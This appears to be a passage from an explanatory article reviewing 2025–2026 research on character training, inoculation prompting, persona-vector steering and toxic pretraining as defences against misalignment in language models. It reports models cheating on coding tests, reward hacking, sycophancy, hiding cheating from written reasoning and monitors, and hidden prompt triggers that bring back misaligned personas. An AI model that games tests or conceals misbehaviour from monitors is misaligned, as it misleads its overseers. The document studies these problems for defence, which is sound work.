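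Khursheed and colleagues also used other language models as monitors to detect the cheating. On one of the two sets of coding tasks, the monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating, apparently because those models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. So character training may have made the remaining misbehaviour harder to notice without making it easier to bring out. In the invented example with three characters, training similarly removed open hostility faster than feigned politeness, but these results don't show that the character-trained models were feigning.

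Most side effects of the additional training seem to show either that the character training still protects the model or that the model is reverting towards its original behaviour. After training that rewarded harmful answers, the original model lied more often on an honesty test, while the character-trained models lied barely more often than before. The preference for America often faded, even when the additional training didn't oppose it, but the preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived. The fading is a reversion because the original model rarely favoured America.

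One result weakly supports Nardo's claim. Before any opposing rewards were applied, two of the three character-trained models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model in simulated workplace scenarios, although their constitutions told them to avoid harm. The third took them about as often. The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so the difference could be due to chance or a side effect of the training method. Showing inversion would require repeated runs and a control model given the same amount of unrelated training.

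The control in the main experiments is also imperfect. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to refuse harmful requests, so the experiments compare some safety training with more of it. The study covers only one model, and its rewards were deliberately artificial. It can't rule out an inversion that appears with initial safety training or only in much larger models.

Two other 2026 studies, which Khursheed and colleagues cite, made the kind of comparison needed to test for inversion. Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models towards beneficial traits and compared them with a baseline given the same amount of computation. The models with these traits better resisted harmful fine-tuning, the opposite of what the Waluigi effect predicts. Colognese and Ward trained models to have characters that favoured cheating, opposed it or were neutral, then rewarded all of them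 for cheating. The anti-cheating models that did learn to cheat were more likely to rationalise it and to leave it out of their written reasoning.

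## Training that deliberately evokes the unwanted behaviour

Training data often teaches a model an unwanted behaviour along with the intended one. For example, coding examples can teach it both to program and to cheat on tests. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use a prompt or a steering vector to evoke the unwanted behaviour deliberately during training, then remove the prompt or vector afterwards. They resemble the "manifest then suppress" strategy, but most have no separate suppression stage.

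### Asking for the bad behaviour

Suppose a training set pairs each coding problem with a solution that cheats by returning the one value the problem's visible test expects. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds to each problem an instruction to write code that passes this test and fails on other inputs. The developer trains the model on the altered problems with the same cheating solutions, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

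Two teams independently developed this technique in 2025 and gave their papers the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it in four settings. The last column of the table gives the correlation across candidate prompts between how strongly a prompt evoked the bad behaviour before training and how well it worked as an inoculation.

| Setting | Model | Wanted | Unwanted | Correlation |
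|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Qwen 2 7B base, Mixtral Instruct | Working code | Code that only passes the visible test | 0.57 (Mixtral) |
| Restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Accurate ratings | High ratings for any review that mentions ambience | 0.90 |
| Greatest common divisors | Gemma 2B Instruct | Correct working | Agreement with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Replies on Reddit | Qwen 2 7B base | Persuasiveness | Harassment | 0.69 |

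In every setting, well-chosen prompts reduced the unwanted behaviour and mostly preserved the wanted one. With two of the four prompts, Qwen wrote more correct solutions than before training, although it had trained only on cheating solutions. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those examples. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write C#, worked much less well, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

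### Why the prompt leaves less to learn

Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the example answers. The gradient that raises a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If a cheating token has a probability of 5 per cent with the plain prompt and 80 per cent with the inoculation prompt, 1 − p falls from 0.95 to 0.20. The model can already produce the answer by following the instruction, so fitting the examples requires less change to its default behaviour.

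Wichers and colleagues turn this into a rough formula:

T(trained, plain prompt) − T(untrained, plain prompt) = k · [T* − T(untrained, inoculation prompt)].

T is how strongly the model shows a trait, T* is the trait's level in the training answers, and k is how much of the change remains once the instruction is removed. Suppose the answers score 90 for brevity, the untrained model scores 30, and k is 1. Ordinary training adds 60 points. If a prompt evokes a score of 80 during training, training adds only 10 points, so the model scores 40 once the prompt is removed. If the prompt evoked a score of 100, training would lower the trait.

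When a training prompt evokes a trait, the model learns less of that trait, whether or not the developer wants it. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were both playful and brief, with a prompt asking for brevity. The model learned nearly as much playfulness as usual and hardly any brevity. But when the replies were empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, probably because playful replies tend to be empathetic too.

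*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this problem. The team trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalised Spanish with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." After training, the model still answered in English and often used capitals, but less than it would have if trained without the prompt. The same experiment on a Qwen model did not reduce its use of capitals.

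They also tested whether a prompt works because of what it evokes. They taught Qwen that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, then trained it on capitalised Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" protected the model from learning Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. A learned association can therefore turn an irrelevant name into an inoculation, though not reliably.

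Two results don't fit this explanation well. None of the prompts for coding problems evoked any cheating in Qwen 2 before training, yet some of them worked. An example of cheating, used as a prompt for Mixtral, also worked well without evoking any cheating before training. The models may have learned to follow these prompts early in training, and the prompts may then have evoked cheating, but nobody has checked this.

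Small changes in the wording of a training prompt can greatly change its effect. Training Gemma with the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced its agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Training with prompts that asked for praise made Gemma praise users less, but it remained just as likely to agree with their mistakes. In some settings, the prompts' protective effect also seemed to weaken with longer training.

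### Larger models and more realistic cheating

Inoculation can also limit emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training data to unrelated questions. Tan and colleagues found that training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it for three datasets, including insecure code. The models still learned to write insecure code, because the prompt described general malice and not the specific flaw.

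Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning for its production models, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) by 75 to 90 per cent. The Alignment Forum post *Training a misaligned reward seeker* lists inoculation among the measures laboratories will need because they won't prevent all reward hacking.

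Other tests are less encouraging. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes fine-tuning on subtler cheating, where the code looks like an honest but lazy attempt. Simple prompts barely reduced the resulting misalignment, but a long prompt adapted from the instructions used to generate the data worked. The post attributes this to "please reward hack" not identifying the behaviour precisely enough. A commenter pointed out that the long prompt might make the model learn less of everything, which the experiment didn't measure. *Steering RL training* reports modest protection in a reinforcement learning benchmark, with some loss of performance and large differences between runs.

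Forbidding the behaviour in the training prompt might increase misalignment, since the model then learns to break an explicit rule. The Anthropic study found that telling a model not to reward hack led to more misalignment when it later learned to do so anyway. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports no such increase in supervised fine-tuning. Misalignment even seemed to fall slightly when the prompt described the hacks as something only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would do, perhaps because the prompt was implausible to the model.

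### Steering towards a trait during training

A vector can replace the prompt. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in activation space that correspond to character traits such as evil or sycophancy (excessive agreeableness). *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compares training with these vectors to inoculation prompting, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

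To find the vector for "evil", the researchers have a language model answer a set of questions under instructions to be evil and again under instructions to be the opposite. Another model filters out answers that don't match the instructions. The researchers then run the model they want to protect on both sets of answers and subtract its mean activations on the second set from those on the first. The result is a vector v that points towards evil. They add a multiple of v to the activations at one layer during training and stop adding it when training ends.

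A simplified example shows why adding an "evil" vector v during training can make a model less evil afterwards. Suppose a component of 3 along v best matches the training answers, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training moves the model's own component towards 3. If steering adds 2, the model only has to learn the remaining 1. If steering adds 5, training pushes the model's own component towards −2 to cancel the excess, and it stays there after the vector is removed.

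Training on strongly evil answers raised Qwen's evil score to 91.7 out of 100. The score reached 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with inoculation. The methods differed much more on a model that was already evil. Compared with continued training without a defence, steering lowered its score by 61 points and inoculation by only 0.7. Part of this gap arose because Grant and colleagues drew each inoculation prompt from a set of three. A single fixed prompt reduced an existing trait somewhat, but much less than steering did.

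Both methods also interfered with harmless learning. When the evil training answers were all in capitals, a model trained with neither method used capitals 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.8 per cent with steering and 54.8 per cent with inoculation. Stronger versions of either method blocked nearly all the evil behaviour, but also kept the model from learning to use capitals.

Grant and colleagues then measured which way training pushed the activations along v. Training pushed them towards evil without a defence, barely moved them along v with inoculation, and pushed them away from evil with steering. Inoculation lowered the model's prediction loss on evil answers from 3.70 to 3.36, as expected if the prompt makes them less surprising. Steering at the standard strength raised the loss to 3.97, about as much as a random vector did, but the random vector gave almost no protection.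 The "less surprising" explanation therefore fits inoculation, while strong steering seems to work by overshooting, as in the example.

The direction of the push matters, but it doesn't fully explain the effect. Forcing the push away from evil throughout one pass over the evil data left the evil score at 0.5, compared with 90.0 normally. Forcing it towards evil while training on ordinary answers produced a score of 97.7 but made the model much less coherent. But removing the component along v left the score at 89.6, so the model can learn the trait through other directions. Results also varied by model and trait. On Llama 3.1 8B, the evil score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with inoculation. For hallucination, steering reduced Qwen's score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

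Prompts can't evoke the trait when a model refuses or is unable to show it. Riché and colleagues instead train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to produce the trait. They keep this adapter attached and frozen while they train a second adapter on the mixed data, then discard the first. This worked in all three of their tests where prompts couldn't evoke the trait, including hate speech and a cipher the model didn't know. Across nine setups, the adapters had a better average trade-off than the other methods, but the uncertainty is too large to say by how much.

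### Does toxic pretraining make toxicity easier to remove?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, applied a related idea much earlier in training. They suspected that a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity poorly, along a direction that overlaps with those of unrelated features. Steering against toxicity would then disturb the other features too. They measure this overlap, or entanglement, as

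E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j,

where each v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew.

They then pretrained versions of OLMo 1B on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus enough posts from the forum 4chan to make up between 0 and 25 per cent of the data. On average, probes detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately in the version with the most 4chan text than in the version with none. The gain is small, but more attention heads reached especially high accuracy, and steering uses these heads.

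The table compares the clean model with the one whose data was 10 per cent toxic. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the model predicts ordinary text less well.

| Treatment | Clean model: toxicity | Loss | 10% toxic data: toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
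| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

The toxic data made the untreated model more toxic and every treated model less toxic, although the difference after supervised fine-tuning was slight. The most persuasive evidence comes from weak steering, which made the model with toxic data less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, while worsening its predictions much less. But strong steering damaged the model with toxic data more than the clean one, which would be surprising if its toxicity direction were simply better separated from everything else. The same strength of steering may have had a larger effect on the model with toxic data.

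The benefit of steering peaked at 10 per cent and then declined. The models were small, with only two pretraining runs for each mixture, so the best proportion for a modern assistant could be very different. The result still supports the idea that a model may need to have seen harmful behaviour in order to avoid it.

A clearly represented trait gives developers a specific target. Li and colleagues' steering needs a direction that tracks toxicity, and an inoculation prompt needs words that the model already associates with the behaviour. Developers can also supply the trait from outside, as Riché and colleagues do with adapters. Controlling a trait well does not necessarily make its opposite inaccessible. Li and colleagues count two features with a cosine of −1 as fully entangled, because moving along one always moves the other. If politeness and toxicity lie on a single axis, the direction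 that removes toxicity can be reversed to restore it.

### The trait stays behind the prompt

An inoculated model has been trained on many examples of the bad behaviour, each with a prompt that asked for it. It may therefore have learned to behave that way whenever a similar prompt appears. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in the format of those 90 answers, the model said "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. They then repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Seven of the ten inoculated models gave the name at most 1 per cent of the time when tested without this prompt. The rate was close to 100 per cent when the prompt was included (excluding one model in which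 the inoculation had failed).

The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the name back at substantial rates, which is more surprising than a model misbehaving when told to. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could evoke broad misalignment in a model inoculated while learning to write insecure code. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that negated inoculation prompts often still evoke misaligned behaviour, though this varies widely between training runs.

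These models seem to respond more to the content the two prompts share than to whether a prompt is affirmative or negative. They may still be able to process "never". Every inoculated example had the affirmative prompt, so training never taught the model to treat the opposite prompt differently. A different inoculation prompt for the Hitler data worked better, and the name returned only under very similar wording.

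Conditional learning can't fully explain why inoculation works. If any cue could confine the behaviour, neutral prompts would protect a model as well as relevant ones do, but in Grant and colleagues' tests, neutral prompts left at least 95 per cent of the evil score in place. In the same study, changing the system prompt at test time removed most of the evil behaviour that remained after inoculation, so the behaviour was partly tied to the training context. Inoculation probably both reduces what the model learns and limits the contexts in which the behaviour appears.

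The risk also depends on how the model is trained. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, restoring the inoculation prompt produced misaligned replies to unrelated questions 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's answers. Harmless and opposite prompts produced none. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports a close replication of the trivia experiment on Qwen3-32B, in which harmless cues produced 3 misaligned replies out of 721. Riché and colleagues found fewer and weaker triggers with their basic adapter than with inoculation prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes another possible remedy, a further round of training that restores the inoculation prompt and teaches the model to answer as if the prompt were absent.

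More conventional remedies can also leave hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but the rate was 25 per cent when they asked for the answers as Python strings. Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code worked better, but even after 10,000 of them, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time in the Python format, about ten times the rate without it.
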